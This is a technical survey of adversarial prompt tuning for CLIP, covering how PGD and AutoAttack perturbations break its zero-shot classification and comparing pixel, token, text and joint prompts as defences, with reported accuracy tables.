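# Visual and joint image-text prompt tuning for the adversarial robustness of CLIP

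## CLIP, adversarial images and where a prompt can be added

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can sort images into categories given only the categories' names. An attacker can make CLIP give the wrong answer nearly every time by changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The most effective known defence, adversarial training, updates a network's weights on attacked images, which takes a lot of computing for a large model. Adversarial prompt tuning also trains on attacked images, but it takes less computing because it freezes the weights and adjusts only a few added inputs, called prompts. Text prompts go next to the category name, visual prompts go into the image or among the image encoder's internal tokens, and joint prompt tuning uses both.

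### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (embeddings) in a shared space. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the embeddings of true pairs and lowered it for mismatched pairs.

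The vision transformer, or ViT, is the image encoder that matters most for prompts. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, adds a "class token", and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. ViT-B/32 uses patches 32 pixels wide, so a square image 224 pixels wide gives 49 patch tokens. The text encoder is also a transformer and works on word tokens.

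To classify an image $x$ into one of $K$ classes, CLIP needs a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". Write $z^{I}$ for the image's embedding and $z^{t_i}$ for the embedding of class $i$'s sentence. The probability of class $i$ is

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(z^{I}, z^{t_i})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos(z^{I}, z^{t_j})/\tau\right)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Dividing by a small $\tau$ spreads the similarities apart before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Radford and colleagues let training set the temperature but capped the scaling at 100, so $\tau$ is at least 0.01.

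Suppose a picture of a cat has cosine similarities of 0.28 with "cat", 0.25 with "dog" and 0.22 with "truck". At $\tau = 0.01$ the scores are 28, 25 and 22, and the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. If an attacker moves the image's embedding so that the similarities become 0.25, 0.27 and 0.22, "dog" gets 88% and "cat" 12%. Each 0.01 change in the gap between two similarities multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the attacker doesn't have to move the embedding far.

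The formula can also be read as an ordinary linear classifier on top of the image encoder. The text encoder produces the classifier's weights, one vector per class, and the same weights are used for every image in the dataset. The wording of the sentences therefore affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of 1,000 object classes) by using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and almost 5% when they also averaged over 80 templates. Ordinary prompt tuning replaces the template's words with vectors that training can adjust freely.

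### Adversarial images and how to make them

An adversarial image is $x + \delta$, where $x$ is a normal image and $\delta$ is a perturbation that an attacker designs to cause an error. The usual threat model requires $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel value can change by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets each value change by at most one level. Work on robust prompts mostly uses 1/255, with 4/255 as a harder setting. The attack is normally "white-box", meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it.

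Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of looking for a bad $\delta$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both attack and defence. It repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

from a starting point that is often random. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips whatever has left the budget. For CLIP the loss is usually the cross-entropy of the formula above, so the attack pushes the image away from its own class sentence and towards the others.

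PGD may not find the worst perturbation, so robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy against a perfect attacker. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This suggested that the bound is fairly tight, and they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. However, their networks were small classifiers of digits and tiny photographs, so the result may not hold for CLIP.

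AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is the usual test of adversarial robustness. It runs several attacks that adjust their own step sizes, and an image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all of them. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used two of these attacks. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other shrinks the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score, rescaled so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The second is particularly useful against CLIP because CLIP's large scores can push the softmax probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the cross-entropy has almost no gradient.

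Zhou and colleagues also attacked an undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 that used hand-written templates. Under 100 steps of PGD (PGD-100) at a budget of 1/255, its average accuracy on 11 datasets fell from 61.91% to 4.26%.

| Dataset | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 at 1/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 (common objects) | 91.50 | 26.23 |
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 87.40 | 3.27 |
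| Food101 (dishes) | 80.50 | 5.03 |
| ImageNet | 62.10 | 1.57 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 45.20 | 0.03 |
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft models) | 19.20 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 11 | 61.91 | 4.26 |

Caltech101 accounts for more than half of the robust accuracy in that average. On most of the other datasets, robust accuracy is close to zero even when the attack changes pixel values by only the smallest amount an image file can store.

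An attack's strength depends on what the attacker tries to achieve and on what the attacker knows. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, ran a PGD attack that only pushed the image's embedding away from its original position, without regard to the text. It left the undefended ViT-B/16 with between 6.4% and 24.4% on eight datasets. AutoAttack, aimed at the match between image and text, left 0.0%. (AutoAttack is the stronger procedure anyway, so the objective doesn't explain the whole gap.)

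In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues fixed the text prompt that CLIP used for classification and varied the prompt that the attacker used to compute gradients. The attack was nearly always strongest when the two prompts were the same, and using a mismatched prompt overstated robust accuracy by up to 3.26 points. This matters when comparing defences. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both encoders but not the tuned prompts, which makes a defence look more robust than it would in the setting of Zhou and colleagues, where the attacker also knows the tuned prompts.

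### Training prompts against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation that increases the loss most for the current weights $\theta$, and the outer minimisation is the training, which changes the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation. In practice, each training step runs a few steps of PGD on a batch, treats the result as the true maximum, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. Real networks and short attacks satisfy the theorem's conditions only roughly.

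Adversarial prompt tuning keeps the inner problem and shrinks the outer one. The weights $\theta$ stay at CLIP's values, and only the prompt $P$ varies:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(P;\, \theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives this form for text prompts, and it also applies to prompts added elsewhere. The loss $L$ is most often the cross-entropy on the attacked image, called TeCoA. Changing $P$ and $\theta$ together can produce every model that changing $P$ alone can, so prompt tuning can at best match full training on the training objective. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify normal images, and a prompt adds very little.

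Adversarial prompt tuning needs two kinds of gradient. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which requires a forward and a backward pass through the entire image encoder at every PGD step. The training step then uses the gradient with respect to the prompt, which is backpropagated through the text encoder for a text prompt and through the image encoder for a visual prompt. Prompt tuning takes less computation and memory than full adversarial training because it doesn't compute or store gradients for CLIP's own weights.

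Adversarial prompt tuning still takes much more computation than ordinary prompt tuning. With an ordinary text prompt and a frozen image encoder, each training image's embedding can be computed once and reused. Adversarial training can't reuse these embeddings, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the prompt does. Zhou and colleagues use two PGD steps during training, so each batch takes three forward and backward passes through the image encoder, including one for the prompt update. Li and colleagues use three steps, so tuning their text prompts takes three forward and backward passes plus a forward pass on the final adversarial images.

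Zhang and colleagues avoid this for text prompts by attacking every training image once, without reference to the prompt, and storing the embeddings of the attacked images. Training then no longer needs the image encoder. On a dataset of pet photographs, this took at most a tenth of the time of adversarial training. Li and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, generating attacks against a fixed template, and found it much less effective than attacking the current prompt at each step. Storing embeddings doesn't work for visual prompts, because a visual prompt changes what the image encoder computes and the stored embeddings would be out of date after the first update.

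Training time depends more on the number of images than on the number of trained values. Zhou and colleagues trained a visual prompt on sixteen ImageNet images per class in 0.65 days on one graphics processor. A larger visual prompt trained on all of ImageNet, which has 80 times as many images, took 49.9 days, or about 77 times as long. Their own joint prompt has six times as many trained values as the small visual prompt, but took only 0.71 days on the same sixteen images per class.

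### Where the prompt goes

A text prompt consists of trained vectors placed before or around the class name in the text encoder's input. Each vector is the size of a word embedding, which is 512 numbers in CLIP's base text encoder. All classes can share one set of vectors, or each class can have its own, in which case the number of vectors grows with the number of classes.

A pixel prompt is a trained pattern either added to the image's pixels or placed around the image as a border. The image encoder receives the altered image and otherwise works as before.

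Token prompts are added one stage later, after the encoder has cut the image into patches. The trained vectors are placed between the class token and the patch tokens, and every layer's attention can then mix them with the image's content. The "deep" version adds new vectors at several layers. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the network discards the outputs at the prompt positions at each of the first $J$ layers and inserts new trained vectors. After layer $J$, it processes the last prompt outputs like any other tokens. The text encoder can have deep prompts in the same way.

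Joint prompting adds vectors to both encoders. The two sets can be independent, or coupled by a trained linear map that computes one from the other.

The table gives the number of trained values for typical set-ups. All rows except the last follow from the vector sizes (768 numbers per token in ViT-B/32's image encoder) and the image size (224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels).

| Place | Set-up | Trained values |
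| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, shared by all classes | 16 vectors | 8,192 |
| Text, separate for each class | 16 vectors, 100 classes | 819,200 |
| Pixels | border 30 pixels wide | 69,840 |
| Image tokens, input only | 5 vectors | 3,840 |
| Image tokens, deep | 2 vectors at each of 9 layers | 13,824 |
| Both sides, independent | 2 vectors per side at each of 9 layers | 23,040 |
| Both sides, coupled | the same, with a map from image to text | about 420,000, as Zhou and colleagues report |

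All of these counts are small compared with the 63 million weights in the base text encoder alone. The coupled prompt has far more trained values than the others, and a single linear map from 768 numbers to 512, which has 393,216 weights, would account for nearly all of them. When a coupled prompt beats an independent one, the coupling and the extra trained values are both possible explanations.

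Text-only adversarial prompt tuning is the natural point of comparison for image-side methods. Li and colleagues call their version APT. At each training step, they attack a batch of images using the current text prompt, then update the prompt's vectors to lower the loss on the attacked batch. Zhang and colleagues do the same with their stored embeddings, and Zhou and colleagues use a 16-vector version, AdvTP, as a baseline. These methods can change the class vectors that CLIP compares the image with, but not where the image encoder puts an attacked image. If a perturbation gives a cat picture the same embedding as a dog picture, no choice of text vectors can tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that text prompts alone are insufficient, since attacked images have quite different features from normal ones and both encoders contribute to the match. This argument shows that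 there is a limit to the robustness text prompts can provide, but experiments are needed to establish how low that limit is and whether a handful of image-side vectors would raise it.

### Standard and robust encoders

Some experiments start with CLIP's image encoder as OpenAI released it (the standard encoder). Others start with a copy whose weights have already been adversarially trained (a robust encoder). Both kinds of paper describe the encoder as frozen, which is true during prompt training but leaves out a large difference, whether the encoder was adversarially trained beforehand.

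Before any prompt training, the standard ViT-B/32 with hand-written templates has 61.91% natural and 4.26% robust accuracy in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Li and colleagues, also before prompt training, measured 45.2% and 32.1% with a robust encoder trained by TeCoA. They used the same 11 datasets and architecture, and also attacked with PGD-100 at 1/255. The two attacks differ slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of 28 points in robust accuracy. So a prompt that reaches 35% robust accuracy has added about 31 points if it started from the standard encoder, and about 3 if it started from the robust one.

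Li and colleagues train some prompts on a single image per class, but TeCoA had already adjusted the encoder's weights on the entire ImageNet training set. They note that this leaves little room for improvement on ImageNet, where the encoder had been trained to work with the hand-written templates.

They also report that their method, APT, needs an encoder that is already robust. APT could not effectively raise the robustness of a standard encoder, and neither could the two alternatives they tried, a pixel prompt and a retrained final layer. They find this "somewhat reasonable" because these methods train so few values. They did not test deep token prompts on both the image and text sides, which Zhou and colleagues train on the standard encoder.

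Robust encoders also differ from one another. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduces FARE, an unsupervised method for training them. FARE does worse than TeCoA on ImageNet, but on other datasets its natural accuracy stays close to that of the original CLIP, with slightly lower robustness. The same comparison includes two ViT-B/32 encoders labelled TeCoA, and the newly trained one clearly beats the original release. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a CLIP-style model from scratch on attacked images, using web-scale data, and improved robustness on ImageNet by about 20% over the best earlier models. To judge a prompt on one of these encoders, one therefore has to subtract the encoder's score without the prompt from the final score.

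## Prompts in pixel space

Training produces one pixel prompt, which is then applied to every image. Adding it to the pixels near the image's edge can hide part of the picture. In *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) instead shrank the image from 224 to 164 pixels across and put the prompt in the empty frame around it. They describe prompting as an adversarial attack in reverse. Prompting uses a single pixel change to raise the probability of the right answer on all images, while an attack uses a separate change for each image to lower it.

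Pixel prompts work well on unattacked images. With CLIP ViT-B/32, average accuracy over 12 datasets was 51.8% with text prompts alone, 76.5% with an added border and 82.5% with the shrink-and-pad version. A linear classifier trained on top of the frozen encoder reached 80.3%. On EuroSAT, the shrink-and-pad prompt raised accuracy from 34.1% to 97.6%. Since a pixel prompt can greatly change a frozen network's behavior, one might expect a prompt trained on attacked images to make the network robust.

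### One pattern for every image

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this, though not on CLIP. They used a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Writing $v$ for the prompt and $\delta$ for the attacker's perturbation, their universal objective is

$$\min_{v}\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(x+v,\, y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta+v,\, y)\right]$$

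The left-hand term rewards correct answers on normal images with the prompt added. The right-hand term is the min-max objective of adversarial prompt tuning. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which weights both terms equally, and used a budget of 8/255.

The universal prompt performed poorly. The network alone had 94.92% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. With the universal prompt, natural accuracy fell 67 points to 27.75%, and robust accuracy was 16.9% under 10 steps of PGD and 16.7% under 100. A prompt trained only on normal images kept 94.48% natural accuracy but gained no robustness. The universal prompt's robust accuracy was about 7 points above the 10% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer, whether attacked or not, since CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class.

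Chen and colleagues put the failure down to limited capacity, since one pattern has to counter perturbations that the attacker tailors to each image. A linear classifier shows the problem more exactly. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. With a prompt and an attack, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + \delta + v) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot \delta + w \cdot v$$

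The prompt's contribution, $w \cdot v$, is the same number for every image. The attacker's best move changes the score by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ (the budget times the sum of the absolute weights), which doesn't depend on $v$. So the prompt can shift the boundary between cats and dogs, exactly as changing $b$ would, but it can't make the score less sensitive to the attack.

Suppose a linear classifier takes images with 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, and its weights average 0.01 in size. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move the score by about 0.96. If every cat scores 0.5 and every dog −0.5, natural accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is 0%. A prompt that adds 0.6 raises the cats to 1.1, so the attacker can no longer push them below zero, but it also raises the dogs to 0.1, so the classifier calls them cats. Natural and robust accuracy are now both 50%. The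 real experiment shows the same pattern of a large loss in natural accuracy and a modest gain in robust accuracy, although a ResNet18 is far from linear.

In a non-linear network the prompt can do more, because the network's sensitivity depends on its input. To first order, the attack changes a score $f$ by $\nabla f(x+v) \cdot \delta$, and the gradient can be smaller at $x+v$ than at $x$. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a prompt pushes that input far enough below zero, no perturbation within the budget can reactivate the unit. This stops the attacker from exploiting the unit, but it also removes the information the unit gave the classifier about the image. A useful prompt would have to silence the units that help attackers most and leave the informative ones working, and the same prompt would have to do this on every image.

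The last condition is hard to meet. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) gives a first-order analysis of shared input patterns, in which success depends on the size of the average input gradient. When the gradients of different images point in different directions, they largely cancel in the average, and a shared pattern can do little to reduce the loss. The attacker avoids this problem because each perturbation follows the gradient of its own image. The prompt's one advantage is that it can be much larger than $\epsilon$.

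### One pattern for each class

An obvious way to add capacity is to train a separate prompt for each class. In the simplest version, Chen and colleagues trained the cat prompt only on cats, the dog prompt only on dogs, and so on. At test time nobody knows which prompt an image needs, so the method tries all ten and picks the class whose own prompt gives that class the highest confidence:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\; f_i(x + v_i)$$

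where $f_i$ is the network's confidence in class $i$. This did even worse than the single prompt, with 19.69% natural and 13.91% robust accuracy. A cat prompt that has only ever met cats can lower its loss by making the network answer "cat" to everything. On a picture of a dog it then acts like the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that makes a network give one chosen answer regardless of the rest of the image. All ten prompts pull towards their own class, and the selection rule can't tell which of them is right.

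The full method, C-AVP (class-wise adversarial visual prompting), therefore trains the prompts together with three more losses:

- The selection loss applies the test-time rule during training. The true class, under its own prompt, should get more confidence than any other class gets under that class's prompt.
- The backdoor loss puts the prompt for class $i$ on images of other classes, and penalises it if the network then prefers class $i$ to the true class.
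- The matching loss asks that the true class get more confidence under its own prompt than under any other.

Each loss stops pushing once the margin reaches 0.1. The ablation, again on the ResNet18, shows how much each contributes.

| Extra losses | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 at 8/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.69 | 13.91 |
| Selection | 22.72 | 13.01 |
| Backdoor | 40.01 | 25.40 |
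| Matching | 17.44 | 11.78 |
| Selection and backdoor | 57.03 | 32.39 |
| Selection and matching | 26.02 | 15.80 |
| All three | 57.57 | 34.75 |

The backdoor loss matters most, and adding the selection loss to it gives nearly the same result as using all three losses. With all three, robust accuracy is 34.75% under 10 PGD steps and 33.63% under 100, about twice what the universal prompt achieved.

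Class-wise prompts may not have made the network's correct answers harder for an attack to change. The three extra losses use only normal images. With the universal prompt, about 61% of the images classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 60% for C-AVP. Robust accuracy doubled because natural accuracy doubled, but natural accuracy was still 37 points lower than with no prompt.

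### Speed and accuracy against other test-time defences

C-AVP changes only the network's input, so Chen and colleagues compared it with three other defences that act at test time. These are slow because they run an optimisation for every image, either to clean the pixels or to correct the network's internal activations. Croce, Gowal and colleagues had already attacked the same three methods on CIFAR-10, adapting the attack to each defence, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The table shows both sets of results, with inference time relative to the plain network.

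| Defence (CIFAR-10, not CLIP) | Inference time | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-10, in Chen and colleagues (%) | Robust accuracy, adapted attack, in Croce and colleagues (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel cleaning, self-supervised | 518× | 85.9 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Pixel cleaning, generative model | 176× | 91.1 | 40.3 | 33.7 |
| Activation correction | 59× | 56.1 | 50.6 | 5.6 (at only 2/255) |
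| C-AVP | 1.4× | 57.6 | 34.8 | – |

C-AVP is 42 times as fast as the quickest alternative. It trails two of the three alternatives on robust accuracy under PGD-10, but that test overstates the robustness of activation correction, which kept only 5.6% accuracy against an adapted attack with a quarter of the budget. Cleaning inputs with a generative model was more robust and has far higher natural accuracy, but it takes 176 times as long to run as the plain network.

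C-AVP's 34% also needs some caution. A fixed pattern has the advantage of involving no test-time optimisation that could hide gradients from an attacker. However, Chen and colleagues describe the test images as adversarial "against the victim model", which doesn't make clear whether the attacker's gradients passed through the prompts. If they didn't, 34% is too high. For comparison, the networks in the study by Croce and colleagues that were already robust without test-time defences scored between 49.3% and 66.6% at the same budget.

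The method would also lose its speed with a large set of classes. Choosing among ten prompts means running the network on ten prompted copies of each image, which a graphics processor can do in parallel, but ImageNet would need a thousand copies of each image. With the 30-pixel border from the earlier table of prompt sizes, the thousand prompts would contain about 70 million trained values, more than CLIP's base text encoder has.

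### Pixel prompts on CLIP

Yang and colleagues ran the fullest test on CLIP, using adversarial visual prompting (AVP) as a baseline for their own joint-prompt method. They started from a robust ViT-B/32 encoder trained with TeCoA and used PGD-100 as the attack. The table compares the robust accuracy of AVP at 4/255 with that of hand-written text prompts and a learned text prompt (APT, with one set of vectors for all classes) on six datasets, with 16 training images per class.

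| Dataset | Hand-written text (%) | Pixel prompt (%) | Learned text prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 10.28 | 11.18 | 12.17 |
| Caltech101 | 42.76 | 44.67 | 56.52 |
| OxfordPets | 14.34 | 15.24 | 20.29 |
| StanfordCars | 0.92 | 1.52 | 7.82 |
| Food101 | 3.19 | 3.50 | 7.94 |
| FGVCAircraft | 0.48 | 1.05 | 5.73 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 18.4 |

The pixel prompt adds 0.9 points on average and the text prompt 6.4. The TeCoA encoder leaves little room for improvement on ImageNet, but the pixel prompt's average gain is small on other datasets too. At 1/255, the pixel prompt adds an average of 2.0 points over the same six datasets, compared with 10.4 for the text prompt. Most of the pixel prompt's gain comes from StanfordCars, where robust accuracy rises from 12.30% to 18.67%, and FGVCAircraft, where it rises from 5.88% to 9.48%. On OxfordPets, robust accuracy falls slightly.

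Training on more data doesn't improve the results much. With 100 images per class, the ImageNet figure at 4/255 is 11.32%. Food101 improves the most, reaching 5.98% with the whole training set, but the text prompt reaches 12.98% with the same images.

Natural accuracy hardly changes either. On ImageNet it goes from 39.63% to 39.61%, whereas Chen and colleagues saw it collapse on CIFAR-10. The different starting points probably explain this. The ResNet18 had no robustness, so training could lower the adversarial loss only by drastically changing the network's behaviour. The TeCoA encoder was already fairly robust, and the prompt had little effect. The prompt is therefore safe to use with very little data, though not useful. With one image per class, AVP leaves ImageNet robust accuracy at 10.41%, while text prompts trained separately for each class lower it to 4.08%.

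Li, Guan and colleagues found that a pixel prompt couldn't effectively raise the robustness of the standard encoder. Work on natural accuracy also points to a shortage of capacity. In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that a single pattern can't capture all the attributes (shape, colour, texture) in the class descriptions. They train several patterns on different groups of descriptions and weight their outputs class by class. Their aim was to improve ordinary classification, but the method would be worth trying on attacked images.

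### Inheriting robustness from the network

If the robustness comes mostly from the encoder, a pixel prompt might still carry it over to a new task with little compute. *Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ImageNet classifiers rather than CLIP. These have no text encoder, so each class in the new dataset has to be matched to one of the ImageNet outputs. The prompts were trained only on normal images. The prompted models had a good deal of robustness when the underlying network was adversarially trained, but none when it was a standard one. Prompts trained on the robust networks also looked like recognisable shapes and textures, whereas those trained on the standard network looked like noise.

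The reported adversarial accuracy overstates robustness because it is measured only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack. On Flowers102 with a robust ResNet50, it is 34.36%, but natural accuracy is 17.70%, so the network still classifies only about 6% of all test images correctly after the attack. The same calculation gives 8% on DTD (a texture dataset) and 10% on OxfordPets. The attack was also weak, a single gradient step (FGSM), so PGD would probably reduce these figures further.

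Training the prompt on attacked images as well barely helped. The surviving share rose from 6.1% to 8.6% on Flowers102 and from 7.9% to 9.1% on DTD, but fell from 10.5% to 9.2% on OxfordPets, and training took about six times as long. Changing how the outputs are used did better on two of the three datasets with almost no extra computation. This method merges the ImageNet outputs into groups, keeps the highest score in each, and matches the new classes to the groups. The surviving share was then 7.8% on Flowers102, 10.4% on DTD and 12.9% on OxfordPets. This gain wouldn't transfer to CLIP, which gets its classes from text and doesn't need to match them to existing outputs. The small and uneven benefit of adversarial training is consistent with the AVP results on CLIP.

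### From shared patterns to corrections for each image

Much of the pixel-space work on CLIP in 2025 and 2026 computes a separate change for each test image instead of using a shared pattern. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced a "counterattack", which pushes an image's embedding away from its current position, on the assumption that an attacker moved it there. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edit one layer of the encoder so that it reacts strongly to attacked images, and correct only the images it flags. At 1/255, this method raised average robust accuracy on 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3%.

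Among these methods, a padded border is the most similar to the pixel prompt. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) pads each image and compares its embedding before and after padding. If the embedding changes a lot, the method treats the image as attacked and trains the padding for one step on augmented copies of the image. With the standard ViT-B/32 under PGD-100 at 4/255, TTP raised average robust accuracy on eight datasets from 0.0% to 39.7% and kept natural accuracy within 0.3 points of CLIP's.

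These numbers are far higher than any a shared prompt has achieved, but training the padding accounts for little of the gain. Fixed padding gave 37.5%, and averaging CLIP's predictions over augmented copies, without any padding, gave 34.3%. These methods probably work because the attacker fitted the perturbation to the original image, and it stops working once the image changes size or position. Li, Pang and colleagues also tested three other standard attacks, but none was designed to work through the padding. Croce and colleagues designed attacks specifically for nine earlier test-time defences, and all nine were less robust than first reported.

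## Learned tokens inside the image encoder

A pixel prompt is applied to the image itself, while a token prompt adds learned tokens to the sequence the image encoder processes. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) developed token prompts for ordinary image classification. A large visual prompt that includes such tokens made CLIP much more robust when trained on all of ImageNet, but a small version trained on a few images per class often failed outright.

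### How a prompt token acts

In CLIP's ViT-B/32, write $I_j$ for the 3,072 colour values in patch $j$. A fixed matrix $W$ turns them into a token of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a vector $u_j$ that marks the patch's position:

$$e_j = W I_j + u_j$$

The class token and the 49 patch tokens make a sequence of 50, and five prompts lengthen it to 55. Jia and colleagues point out that the prompts' place in the sequence makes no difference, because they are inserted after the encoder has added the position vectors.

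Each layer then computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update patch $i$, it scores the patch's query against all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values, with weights from a softmax over the scores $s_{ik}$. In a single attention head, the result with prompts can be split into two parts:

$$o_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,a_i + \alpha_i\,b_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{prompts}} e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_{k \in \text{all tokens}} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

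Here $a_i$ is the average over the image's own tokens, $b_i$ is an average of the prompts' values, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prompts. This share depends on the patch, so the same prompt can have a strong effect on one patch and almost none on another. Suppose there is one prompt and all 50 image tokens score 0. If the prompt also scores 0, it gets about 2% of the attention. If the patch's query matches the prompt's key well enough for a score of 3.9, the prompt gets about half, which halves the image tokens' contribution to the average.

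A pixel prompt has no such direct control. Because $W$ is linear, adding a trained pattern $v$ to the pixels, as in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022), changes the token for patch $j$ to

$$W(I_j + v_j) + u_j = e_j + W v_j$$

which is the same shift for every image. The shift does change the patch's query and key, and so affects attention indirectly, but those vectors still depend on whatever the picture shows in that patch. A token prompt at the first layer has a key and a value that training can set without any interference from the picture.

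Learned prompt tokens don't filter out adversarial perturbations. The perturbation is already in the patch tokens when the prompts enter, and each layer adds the attention output to a token instead of replacing it, so the perturbed content carries on to the next layer. An attacker who can compute gradients through the prompts can also look for perturbations that steer attention away from the prompts.

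In the shallow version, the prompts enter once and then pass through the layers like any other token, picking up information from the image on the way. The deep version starts afresh at each layer $i$:

$$[x_i,\, \_\,,\, E_i] = L_i([x_{i-1},\, P_{i-1},\, E_{i-1}])$$

where $x$ is the class token, $E$ the patch tokens and $P_{i-1}$ the new prompts for that layer. The blank stands for the discarded outputs at the prompt positions. Deep prompts can thus act directly on the more abstract features of later layers, at the price of more trained values. With 50 prompts in a 12-layer encoder, the shallow version has 38,400 and the deep version 460,800, or about 0.5% of the encoder's weights.

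Jia and colleagues trained deep prompts and a new linear classifier on 24 tasks with unattacked images. This was more accurate than full tuning, which retrains the whole network, on 20 of the tasks. On the five fine-grained datasets among the 24, accuracy averaged 89.1% with deep prompts, 88.5% with full tuning and 84.6% with shallow prompts.

### Prompts compared with weight tuning

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for robustness. They trained CLIP on attacked ImageNet images, once by tuning a visual prompt and once by tuning the encoder's weights, and tested both versions on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They wanted robustness that carries over to classes outside the training data. They also introduced the text-based TeCoA loss.

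The averages come from the leaderboard that the same group published with its code, *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023).

| Method (CLIP ViT-B/32) | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 64.56 | 6.57 |
| Weight tuning, standard adversarial training | 18.49 | 10.62 |
| Visual prompt, TeCoA loss | 53.00 | 32.00 |
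| Weight tuning, TeCoA loss | 55.97 | 38.18 |

With the TeCoA loss, weight tuning beats visual prompting by 6.2 points of robust accuracy and 3.0 points of natural accuracy. The prompt still achieves about four-fifths of weight tuning's gain in robustness without changing the encoder's weights. Without text in the loss, Mao and colleagues found visual prompts more effective than weight tuning.

The table suggests why, since standard adversarial training of the weights lowered natural accuracy from 64.56% to 18.49%. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, explain that this training matches image features to "one-hot" labels, which mark the right class with a 1 and all others with a 0. These labels carry no information about how classes relate to one another, so the robustness is limited to the trained task. The loss also does nothing to keep image embeddings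 close to the matching text embeddings, and CLIP needs that match to recognise new classes. A prompt has too few trained values to move the embeddings as far, which probably limits the damage. When the loss includes the text embeddings, it keeps the image embeddings close to them by itself, and the greater capacity of weight tuning becomes an advantage.

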